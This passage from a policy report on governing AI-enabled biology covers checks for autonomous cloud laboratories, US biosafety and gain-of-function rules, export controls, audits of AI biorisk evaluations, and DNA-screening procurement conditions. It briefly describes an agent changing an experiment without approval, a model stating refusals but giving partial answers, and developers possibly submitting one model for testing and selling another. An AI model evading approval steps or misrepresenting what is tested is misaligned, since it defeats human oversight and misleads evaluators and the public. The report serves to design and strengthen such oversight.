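The proposals so far contain five checks. Turner wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them, control access and record who authorised the work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, said the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan that includes explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

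Suppose a small company that makes diagnostic kits asks a cloud laboratory for the cheapest recipe for a fluorescent protein, much as OpenAI asked Ginkgo. The company sends the DNA for the protein and lets an AI agent plan the rounds of testing.

The laboratory first verifies that the customer's company exists, that the applicant works there and that a named person is responsible for the project. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, question how well a provider could verify such claims. They expect the check to hinder states less than groups without state backing, because a covert state programme could apply through a real university.

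Next, the laboratory screens the whole experiment, considering the ingredients together with the DNA, the planned steps, the purpose of the work and anything that will leave the building. The ingredients alone reveal little, because the same salts, amino acids and bacterial extract can make many different proteins. Screening by DNA suppliers can't replace this check, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA did, places no order for a supplier to examine.

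The request for the fluorescent protein passes screening, and it needs no human authorisation because it falls outside the classes of work that the laboratory has listed as requiring it. Those classes might include live pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms. Suppose that in the fourth round the agent proposes making the protein in living, genetically modified bacteria because that would be cheaper. The project now falls within a listed class, so a person must approve the change before the robots continue. A laboratory that screened only the original request would miss this change.

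Someone must also be able to pause the run. This requires a plan for each stage, such as chilling or destroying the samples, because biological processes continue after the robots stop. In Ginkgo's project, each plate was meant to incubate for 20 hours, and the reactions would have continued in the incubator even if every robot arm had stopped.

Finally, the laboratory needs to record who approved the change to living bacteria and whether that person saw the agent's full plan. According to Brockmann and colleagues, automated laboratories already log every action and all the data, and investigators could use these logs as evidence. But a log of what the robots did may not include these details about the approval.

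An evaluator would have to test each check for two kinds of error.

| Check | Dangerous error | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer verification | Accepts an application from an invented company | Rejects a genuine company that is small or new |
| Experiment screening | Passes a planted request that it should stop | Stops harmless work |
| Human authorisation | The change never reaches a person, or the person approves it without noticing a planted problem | Harmless requests wait for a person who didn't need to see them |
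| Pause | Samples take too long to reach a safe state, or never do | The system halts for no good reason and ruins the samples |
| Records | An auditor can't find who approved a change | The audit reports tampering where there was only a routine change, such as a new batch of reagent |

Testers can check a laboratory's screening without dangerous material. The laboratory could put a harmless dye-making bacterium on its prohibited list for a month, and the evaluator could then try to get disguised requests for it past the screen. This would show whether the laboratory enforces its own list when a request is indirect or changes halfway through. A pass wouldn't prove that the screen recognises real threats, because a harmless stand-in may be easier or harder to recognise.

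The number of planted requests matters a great deal. If a screen catches all $n$ of them, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 20 successes and no failures, the screen might still miss 14% of such requests. The evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row to lower that figure to 1%. A report that the screen caught every test case is therefore of little use unless it also gives the number of cases and how varied they were.

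False alarms add up when an agent keeps changing the experiment. If a screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless plates, a project with 480 plates, like Ginkgo's, would have about five false alarms on average. Five interruptions in six months may be tolerable. At a rate of 10% there would be about 48, and staff would probably start approving flagged plates without checking them.

A laboratory could reduce the burden by approving a range of experiments in advance. The diagnostics company's approval might fix the DNA, the list of ingredients and their maximum amounts, so the agent would need new permission only to go outside those limits. Ginkgo's project worked a little like this for practical reasons, since staff decided which of the new ingredients GPT-5 requested to buy. The approach suits a recipe for one harmless protein, but safe limits would be much harder to set for a laboratory that accepts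 any request in molecular biology.

### Testing the whole laboratory

Turner argues that evaluators should test what users can do with the complete system, including whether it stops prohibited experiments before they run. Testing only the agent would leave out the instruments. The five checks need to be tested both separately and together, as do the layers of safeguards around a model.

A standard also needs to evaluate the laboratory's own capabilities, and the most direct way would be to adapt Active Site's trial. Beginners would attempt a harmless task, such as growing cells, and the organisers would randomly assign half of them to an autonomous laboratory and half to an ordinary one with the same AI models. The organisers would have to record every minute of skilled help from the laboratory's staff, or they might credit the machine with the expertise of a technician who fixed a blocked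 pipette or noticed a cloudy solution.

Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* proposes six levels of laboratory autonomy, modelled partly on the levels for self-driving cars. A scale like this could indicate how much human supervision remains, but it doesn't measure danger. A fully autonomous laboratory that can only measure the strength of a dye is less worrying than a partly automated one that grows viruses.

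### Accidents

Most of these proposals mainly address misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues for more attention to accidents, which are frequent but usually less severe. Sudarshan and Hersman expect AI to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff, who mean no harm but work at the edge of normal rules.

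Automation could make each experiment safer and still increase the total number of accidents. If it halved the accident rate per experiment but led to ten times as many experiments, there would be five times as many accidents. Those accidents might injure fewer people, because robots would be handling the viruses and needles. But the staff who clean, repair and restock the machines would still be at risk, especially if they didn't know what an AI agent had been growing.

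GovAI proposes physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, with stop conditions that require an experiment to halt for review. These conditions would trigger the pause in the earlier example. A laboratory might set one stop condition for a failed air filter and another for a result far outside the expected range. The second matters more in an autonomous laboratory, because an agent might treat a surprising result as progress and pursue it, whereas a biologist might stop to find out what happened.

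Sudarshan and Hersman also want a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI. Under their proposal, insurers and investors would take biosafety standards into account, and anyone seeking access to high-risk biological models would need a biosafety certificate or similar assurance. They present biosafety as a foundation for measures against misuse, not a replacement for them. That seems right, since someone with bad intentions could follow every containment rule while making something too dangerous to release or even to create.

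### Where existing rules stop

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a draft biosafety policy on August 19, 2026, and took comments until October 19. NIH's current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all laboratory biomedical research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves toxins, microbes that cause disease in people, or genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. The policy would not cover the diagnostics company's original request, because a harmless protein made without living cells fits none of these categories.

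The draft would apply to all such research at an institution that receives any NIH money, including work that someone else funds. The institution would also be responsible for research it sponsors elsewhere, so a university that hired a cloud laboratory would probably have to make sure the work there complied. A private laboratory with no NIH funding and only private customers would have no obligations under the draft.

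The draft reporting template that NIH (2026) issued with the policy would require institutions to report equipment failures and losses of containment only if they posed a significant risk to human health. If a robot mixed up two samples without raising an alert, the error might therefore go unreported if nobody was exposed. GovAI's registry of near misses could record such cases.

A second US policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could have significant consequences for society by making a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent body must first review research that might have such a result. The White House science office approved the policy on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy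 for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came from such work. An autonomous laboratory can go from designing an agent to making it without any further human decision, so the experiment has to be checked before the robots start.

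Lead researchers must also halt work immediately if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify their funder and institution within 24 hours. They can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report it. A scientist who lets an agent choose the next experiment overnight can't reliably meet this duty without alerts and a way to pause the run.

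The policy's reach depends mainly on federal funding. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must assess all their research in the field, whoever pays for it. Others are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though refusing may affect their eligibility for federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance.

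The seven outcomes are a sensible starting point for a laboratory's screening list, but microbiologists think the policy already covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories could impede responses to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. An automatic screen that applied the same categories without expert review would probably stop a good deal of vaccine research.

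Export controls don't depend on funding, but they generally apply only when something crosses a border. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examined each stage of using a cloud laboratory, based on the lists of the Australia Group, through which 43 participants coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. A customer may need a licence to ship a listed pathogen to a laboratory abroad, and the laboratory may need one to ship a listed pathogen back.

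Export controls are much weaker if the laboratory supplies the materials and returns only data. Instructions and results can count as controlled technology, but basic scientific research is generally exempt, and Brockmann and colleagues think most of a cloud laboratory's output could qualify for that exemption. Countries also disagree about whether giving a foreign customer online access to software is an export. Exporters may need a licence for an unlisted item if they know it is meant for a weapons programme, but there are few warning signs when the work involves a new, unlisted agent.

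The table shows how these rules would apply to four cases of work with a dangerous pathogen, assuming that the NIH draft becomes final and the private laboratories receive no federal money.

| Case | NIH draft | High-risk research policy | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NIH-funded university uses its own autonomous laboratory | Applies | Applies | Only if something crosses a border |
| The university hires a private US cloud laboratory | Probably applies, through the university | Probably applies, through the university | Only if something crosses a border |
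| A private US company hires the same laboratory | Doesn't apply | Encouraged only | Only if something crosses a border |
| A foreign company hires it and exchanges only data | Doesn't apply | Encouraged only | Unclear |

The last two rows show the main gap. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that cloud laboratories have no uniform or mandatory way to screen customers or experiments. Requirements based on biosafety levels, the standard grades of laboratory containment, apply to these laboratories only if they receive federal funding. The Belfer report proposes rules for every laboratory, with stricter ones for riskier work, and would extend the biosafety-level requirements to all commercial cloud laboratories in the United States. It also calls for a law on high-risk research that covers private companies, and for international standards that cover foreign providers.

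Tiered rules would barely affect the diagnostics company, since its protein needs little containment. But biosafety levels specify how to contain an organism, not who the customer is or whether the experiment is justified. The proposed law on high-risk research would address some of this, but a standard for cloud laboratories would still need checks on the customer and the experiment as separate requirements.

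Some would object that cloud laboratories are too few and too limited to deserve their own rules. Brockmann and colleagues judged in 2025 that cloud laboratories could help mainly with developing and testing a weapon, and that producing one on a military scale without detection was highly unlikely. Someone who wanted unusual biological work done might find it easier to hire a contract research organisation, where people carry out the experiments. This is a good argument against singling out robots, and the Belfer proposal avoids doing so by covering contract research organisations too. A standard could do the same by basing its requirements on the work a customer requests, whether a robot or a technician does it.

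## Who would check that a standard has been met?

A cloud laboratory could claim to run all five checks proposed for such laboratories without running any. Developers could likewise promise tests and not carry them out. A standard therefore also needs conformity assessment, in which a company shows that it meets the standard and someone else may check. Nobody has set up a formal system for doing this with AI biorisk tests. Developers mostly vouch for their own results, though some also let outsiders test their models, often under conditions the developer sets.

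### From a declaration to a government test

Suppose a standard specified the method for the yoghurt trial. Developer A says it followed that method and that 45% of beginners succeeded with its model and 30% without it. There are several ways to check these claims.

| Form | What happens | What it could catch | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A states that it met the standard | Nothing, unless a whistleblower or a later check contradicts A | Nothing |
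| Document review | An outsider reads A's published report | Missing or contradictory details | Knowledge of the standard |
| Outside audit | An outsider inspects the raw data and interviews staff | Participants whom A left out of the results | Confidential records, and biologists who can interpret them |
| Outside test | An outsider runs its own trial or benchmark | A model that helps more than A's trial suggested | The model itself, biologists and secure storage for the test |
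| Government test | An agency does the same with secret information about attackers | A threat that A and private auditors don't know about | All of this, plus legal power if A refuses |

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is an example of document review. The Norwegian research institute compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. It did not test the models. This kind of review can identify missing numbers but usually can't detect incorrect ones.

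To find a wrong number in a developer's test results, a tester needs access both to a version of the model that doesn't refuse and to the version the public will use, with every filter switched on. Each side also has secrets to protect, because the tester could leak the model or its dangerous answers, and the developer could train the model on the test questions.

Failing a test must also have consequences. As SecureBio points out, nothing requires developers to act on what outside evaluators find. The US government intervened in the dispute over Claude Fable's cyber safeguards, but it improvised. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions. The government could end up improvising again in a dispute over biological risk unless a standard specifies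 in advance who may delay a release and on what evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits from level 1 to level 4, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. It puts the best current practice at level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the whole company. Only a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even the best audit available today could miss it.

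### What outside testers have been given

Governments already do some testing, with the developer's consent. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of work between OpenAI and CAISI on capabilities including chemistry and biology. UK AISI had been red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards across several products since May 2025.

Private testers have published more about their working conditions. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's outer biology filter switched off. Three of its biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning the models. The models still refused many requests. In the ABLE task that asks for a complete protein-design plan, the newer version stated a refusal in every run, though it often then gave part of an answer.

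SecureBio therefore couldn't measure the model's full ability. It couldn't judge the public version's refusals either, because the filter was off, and it did not systematically try to get around the safeguards. Its access improved with later models.

| Model | What SecureBio received | What limited the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Two pre-release versions for about a week | Both still refused many requests |
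| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Several pre-release versions, including one without learned refusals | SecureBio tested the safeguards only after a limited release |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | A pre-release version, one without learned refusals and two with safeguards | The scores on knowledge tests came from a version that could still refuse |

SecureBio could measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to evade synthesis screening only because it had access to a version without refusals. The launch version refused the test outright, while the version without refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the corresponding version of Astra then scored very slightly higher still.

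SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that "was stated to be" representative of the one OpenAI would launch, and had to take OpenAI's word for it. A standard could require someone the developer doesn't control to take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file at the time of the test and again at release.

SecureBio publishes its terms of work, which build on AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It chooses its own methods, discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers see its report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in the report. These are good terms, but they bind only SecureBio, so a developer that dislikes them can hire another evaluator or none at all.

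Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September system card itself. Outside organisations helped build some of the biological tests, and outside experts helped red-team the model, generally using an earlier version with its safeguards removed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessment can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise. Helping to build a test supplies expertise, but it does much less to confirm the results if the developer runs the test and reports the results itself.

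### Licensed auditors and verification organisations

Six companies have promised under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, which makes it more urgent to decide who is qualified. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the federal government license private firms for the job. The proposal adapts an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and the licensed firms would work out the technical requirements, audit developers and fine those that fall short. Government-appointed experts would assess the firms. Because developers would have to buy these services, investors would have a reason to build up testing capacity.

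A Virginia senate bill would have let "independent verification organizations" apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The legislature ordered a study instead. The act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a joint commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether a framework for these organizations was feasible. If the commission favoured one, it also had to consider licensing and which agency could run the framework. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the study's budget as $25,000.

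The two plans differ most in what happens to a company that fails. The Belfer auditors could fine it. Under the framework being studied in Virginia, as SecureBio describes it, companies would volunteer for checks and earn a seal of approval if they passed, so a company that expected to fail could choose not to be checked.

Virginia's act covers injury and property damage in general and doesn't mention biology. Under the act, the commission is to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist. This is an obstacle for biorisk because Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence for a common threshold. A verification organisation could confirm that Developer A ran its trial properly, but it would have no agreed way to certify that the model was safe enough.

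A general licence to verify AI also wouldn't show that the holder employs a virologist. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This new body could start from AEF-1 and NAAIMES. The network behind NAAIMES has ten members, including the EU, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, so a shared basis might also help members accept each other's auditors.

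### How the United States checks medical laboratories

Medicine offers a well-tested comparison. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, or CLIA, require almost every US laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes to hold a federal certificate. About every two years, the government or an approved private body such as the College of American Pathologists inspects each laboratory that does more than simple tests. The government also re-inspects some laboratories that private bodies have approved.

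These laboratories must also pass proficiency tests. For most kinds of analysis, an approved organisation sends them five samples three times a year, and they have to get at least four right. They must handle the samples as they would a patient's. A laboratory that gets each sample right 80% of the time would still pass a round with probability

$$5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.74,$$

so one pass shows little and the rounds have to continue.

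The blood-testing company Theranos exposed a weakness in this system by holding a certificate while giving patients unreliable results. According to former employees, it ran proficiency samples on commercial machines instead of its own devices. But the regulator had the power to act, and after a more thorough inspection in late 2015, it moved in July 2016 to revoke the certificate of the company's California laboratory and to bar the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

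An AI evaluator such as SecureBio is like the medical laboratory, and the accreditor would test the evaluator's skill. The accreditor could train harmless invented facts into a model so that they emerge only under certain prompts, send the model to every applicant and see which applicants find the facts. The Theranos case is also a reason to require the fingerprint, because an AI developer could likewise submit one system for testing and sell another.

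A medical laboratory's glucose result can be checked against the blood sample's true level, but nobody knows an AI model's true uplift. When the true value of a medical sample is uncertain, organisers can compare each laboratory's answer with those of many others. That method is less reliable for AI because only a few evaluators test it for biological risk, and if they all use SecureBio's questions, they could agree with each other and still be wrong.

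### Money, skills, secrecy and speed

A common concern is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. The Belfer Center warns that this could repeat the problems with credit-rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis, and proposes that developers fund the system but neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pool their money in a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. Pooling would stop an auditor from depending on a single client, but the industry might still control the fund, so it would be safer for a public body to collect the money and assign the auditors. Medical laboratories pay for their own inspections, which suggests that such payment is tolerable if a regulator can re-inspect.

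The shortage of people is harder to fix. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, published by FAR.AI, describes SecureBio as one of the few organisations working on AI and biology together. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models and also works for CAISI and the EU AI Office. Signature Science has a contract with CAISI and helped build tests that Anthropic uses. A ban on auditors who have worked for developers would exclude much of the available expertise. Waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would further reduce the number of people available.

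High pay would help, as the Belfer Center suggests. Consortia would too, because few tasks need one person with skills in both biology and AI testing. A virologist can mark answers without knowing how to run an AI agent, and checking whether a study dropped participants doesn't require an auditor to know virology. A workable first rule might require auditors to disclose past clients and bar them from certifying tests they built for the same developer.

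Outsiders also can't tell whether secret test questions are any good. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible, with enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. SecureBio's private questions can reveal that a model has learned the shared ones, but not that both sets are poor. An accreditor could have a second group of biologists answer and criticise a random sample of the private questions under the same secrecy rules. The public would still have to take the findings on trust, but would not be relying only on the evaluator.

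Inspection every two years suits a blood laboratory but is too infrequent for AI models, whose BioTIER scores SecureBio has seen change from one day to the next. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and let it expire when they no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed a filter. They would combine occasional deep audits of the company with new reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring in between. An accreditor can reasonably renew an auditor's licence every two years if the auditor's findings about a model expire much sooner. But each new review needs more of the same scarce biologists, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

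### Academic models and laboratories

Outside checkers can usually get access to a biological model made by a small academic group. Anyone can download Evo 2, for example, and outside groups have examined it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes one such project, which added to the evidence that filtering the training data may not remove harmful knowledge. The project needed no permission, but it came too late to affect the model's release.

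Academic groups lack money and someone to ask before publication. Critics of complex AI rules, including David Sacks, argue that they favour large companies that can afford to comply, and a compulsory private audit would be especially hard for a university group to afford. Most such groups could make a short declaration, subject to random checks for accuracy. A public service could test the few models that might cross a threshold, free of charge. It would have to be quick, because scientists would have good reason to resent a slow one.

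An auditor has to visit an autonomous laboratory to plant test requests, watch the laboratory pause its work and compare the records with what the robots did. The auditor would also see customers' unpublished experiments, so confidentiality rules would have to protect them as well as the operator. CLIA is a closer model for these laboratories, because an inspector can plant a request whose right answer is known. But CLIA's inspectors deal mainly with routine tests, whereas a cloud laboratory may run a new experiment every day and change its screening software between visits. An auditor would therefore learn more from surprise requests throughout the year than from a scheduled inspection, if the operator can't tell which customers are auditors.

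## Can purchasing and funding rules make the standards bind?

Under a voluntary standard, a developer that skips a promised test risks little more than its reputation, even if an auditor finds out. A government can add a penalty by refusing to buy from that developer or fund it. The United States has recently taken this approach with synthetic DNA. It could work for AI too, but only with organisations that want public money, and only if the standard is precise enough for someone to check compliance.

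### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

An agency writes the standard into a tender or the terms of a grant. The supplier then submits either test results or an attestation, which is simply a statement that it meets the standard, and someone checks the submission. If the statement is false or the supplier fails the test, the supplier loses the contract, repays the money or can't compete for later awards.

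US law already punishes lying at the second step. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowing, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. The false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay, so an agency should write in the contract that it will pay only suppliers that meet the standard.

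The Act is much easier to apply to precise statements than to vague ones. If Developer A attests that its model gives "no significant uplift", a prosecutor will struggle to prove this false, because nobody has defined "significant". If A attests that it gave the comparison group in its yoghurt trial a search engine and reported every participant's result, a prosecutor can check this against the trial's records. Agencies should therefore ask developers to attest to methods and results, and judge the risk themselves.

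Whether the threat works depends on money. Let $V$ be a supplier's profit from public business, $C$ the cost of meeting the standard, $p$ the chance of exposure if it lies, and $F$ what exposure would cost it. A supplier that cares only about profit will comply honestly if

$$V > C \quad \text{and} \quad pF > C.$$

A purchasing condition is weakest when a developer has the most to lose from the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent test costs $2 million, the government's business is worth $5 million, and being caught falsely claiming to have had the test done would cost $30 million. Lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above one in fifteen, so thorough checks on a random tenth of suppliers would be enough to deter it. But if the developer expects the test to delay its public release by a month, at a cost of $40 million, it would do better to give up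 the government's business.

US agencies can take all of these steps without a new statute, as long as the law behind the funding programme allows the condition. Funding conditions don't bind anyone who takes no federal money. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that many commercial suppliers of DNA fall outside federal funding rules but pose similar risks, and asks Congress for clearer authority to regulate them. Congress would also have to create any new tax credit or federal protection from lawsuits, and it controls the budgets of the agencies that do the checking.

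### What happened with synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening was voluntary for more than a decade. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government issued guidance in 2010, suppliers turned it into industry standards, and the government revised it in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a funding requirement. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) only recommended screening to suppliers, but it restricted where many of their customers could buy. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

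Suppliers could easily produce proof of compliance. *Customers* (2025), a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told buyers they could check a supplier's website for a statement that it followed the framework. In its three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies says that it complies and will update the statement if anything changes, but it gives no test results. The statement may well be true, but a buyer couldn't have told whether it was.

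The requirement was due to start on April 26, 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, and on May 5 he issued his own, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Trump's order also renewed the funding condition, as Hopkins notes. The AI Action Plan that July went further and called for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. But the 90-day deadline passed without a new text. In June 2026, more than 400 days after Trump's order, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to ask whether a replacement existed.

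The new U.S. DNA screening policy arrived on November 5, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy comes fully into force only in October 2027, about two and a half years after the original start date. Both administrations supported screening and it was still delayed, so a condition that one of them opposed could disappear altogether.

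The new policy replaces self-attestation with checks by NIST. The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by the CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. The table compares the policy's main steps with what a similar rule for AI models would need.

| Step | Synthetic DNA under the 2026 policy | A similar rule for AI models |
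|---|---|---|
| Set the condition | Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy from an approved supplier | The contract or grant names a test method and the version of the model to test |
| Provide evidence | The supplier verifies customers, sends orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to a NIST-verified screener, and keeps records for at least eight years | The developer hands over full results, with the settings and the raw data |
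| Check it | NIST red-teams screeners and suppliers | An outside evaluator tests the model, including a version that doesn't refuse |
| Impose a cost | Buyers who break the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years; the False Claims Act applies | The agency withholds payment, then ends the contract |

The penalties are severe, and NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will have good reason to police their own laboratories. But an agency whose staff depend on one company's language model would probably hesitate to exclude that company for five years. The company would know this, so a smaller penalty that the agency would actually impose might deter it more.

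### Why the DNA rule was ready to enforce

Screening already had a test that suppliers accepted. EBRC (2025), an American consortium of researchers in engineering biology, reported that NIST's test data set worked well and that industry generally supported the pass-or-fail measures. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that low-cost tools helped screening spread. It names three free ones, including the Common Mechanism from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Free tools also weaken the objection that a compulsory standard protects large firms from small competitors.

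Evaluations of AI for biological risk have no agreed pass mark yet, so an agency that required models to pass would have to set the threshold itself. Good laboratory trials also take months. The agency could sensibly begin by requiring developers to report their evaluations according to criteria such as STREAM, which they can meet whatever the results.

An agreed test can also go out of date, as a list of known dangers does when AI designs new ones. CSIS counted only 63 regulated toxins and pathogens on the government's main list in 2025. EBRC wanted the definition of a dangerous sequence to expand within 18 months beyond named organisms to cover what a sequence could do. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, so the standard can change without a new policy. An AI contract could likewise refer to NIST's current method. Developers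 would reasonably object to accepting unknown future costs, so the contract should give them notice of each change and a way to withdraw.

NIST may not have the money to carry out its duties, which the policy makes "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. If the checks come late, agencies will have to postpone the requirement or go back to relying on suppliers' own assurances.

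### Gaps in coverage

Biosecurity specialists quoted in the *Science* report described several ways around the DNA policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that someone could split an order among suppliers, in pieces too short to need screening. Hopkins had proposed a partial answer in 2025, a secure database that would compare orders across suppliers without revealing their customers to each other. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require them to. The old machines pose much the same problem as open weights, because both are already in users' hands when new safeguards are introduced.

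The largest gap is privately funded purchases. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen them all, but NTI says nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier to screen, and bills that would do so are pending.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) show in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* why partial coverage may protect less than it seems to. They work at Sentinel Bio, which helped fund Active Site's trial. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random would then fail 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knows which suppliers don't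 screen could succeed every time.

For this reason Monrad and colleagues also want policies to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers reduces that uncertainty, but buyers need the list to comply. Some uncertainty would remain, because a supplier that isn't on the list may still screen orders. Published refusal scores for AI models create the same problem, because they help careful buyers but can also help malicious users find the most permissive model.

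### Two proposals for AI

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose making compliance with biosafety and biosecurity rules a condition of federal research funding. They also propose that government purchasing favour organisations with independent audits, robust red-teaming and sequence screening. These preferences would accompany binding rules on testing. Alone, they may have little effect, because a developer with the best or cheapest model could skip the audits and still win the contract.

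SecureBio proposes a firmer but narrower rule that would require an independent evaluation of the biological capabilities of any model the government buys or deploys. The rule would apply to leading developers that want government customers, but not to a university that receives a grant or a laboratory that rents out its robots. SecureBio would probably gain work from the rule, so agencies should let other qualified evaluators compete for that work.

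Purchasing rules usually protect the buyer, as when an agency tests a vehicle's brakes before buying it. Here the main danger comes from other users of the same model, not from the agency's staff. The rule should therefore cover the public version as well as the one the agency receives. Otherwise, a developer could submit a heavily restricted government edition and leave its public model untested. A developer could fairly object that the agency would be regulating sales it had no part in. But much of the cost of testing is in setting up the trial or benchmark, so adding the public version should cost the developer relatively little.

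The US government already uses its purchasing power to influence AI companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security cites a July 2025 order that barred the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The June directive also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, expect the directive to lead to new contract requirements for AI companies that work with the Pentagon or intelligence agencies.

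Such broad discretion would be a poor basis for testing biological risk. A company can't prepare for a test whose content depends on an official's view of its conduct, and it may suspect that a finding about biological risk is punishment for something else. A published method, an evaluator outside the agency and a right to contest the result would reduce these problems.

Governments can also attach conditions to the computing power they provide. Hopkins suggests that CAISI identify biological datasets that could increase the risk of a pandemic, and that scientists who receive federal funding or government-funded computing follow rules on access to them. This could work well for academic biological models, whose developers often can't afford to train large models without help. It would have much less effect on a company with its own data centres.

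### One agency, three conditions

If a federal health agency buys a language model for its staff, funds a university's biological model and rents time in an autonomous laboratory, it could set one condition for each.

| What the agency pays for | The condition | Who checks |
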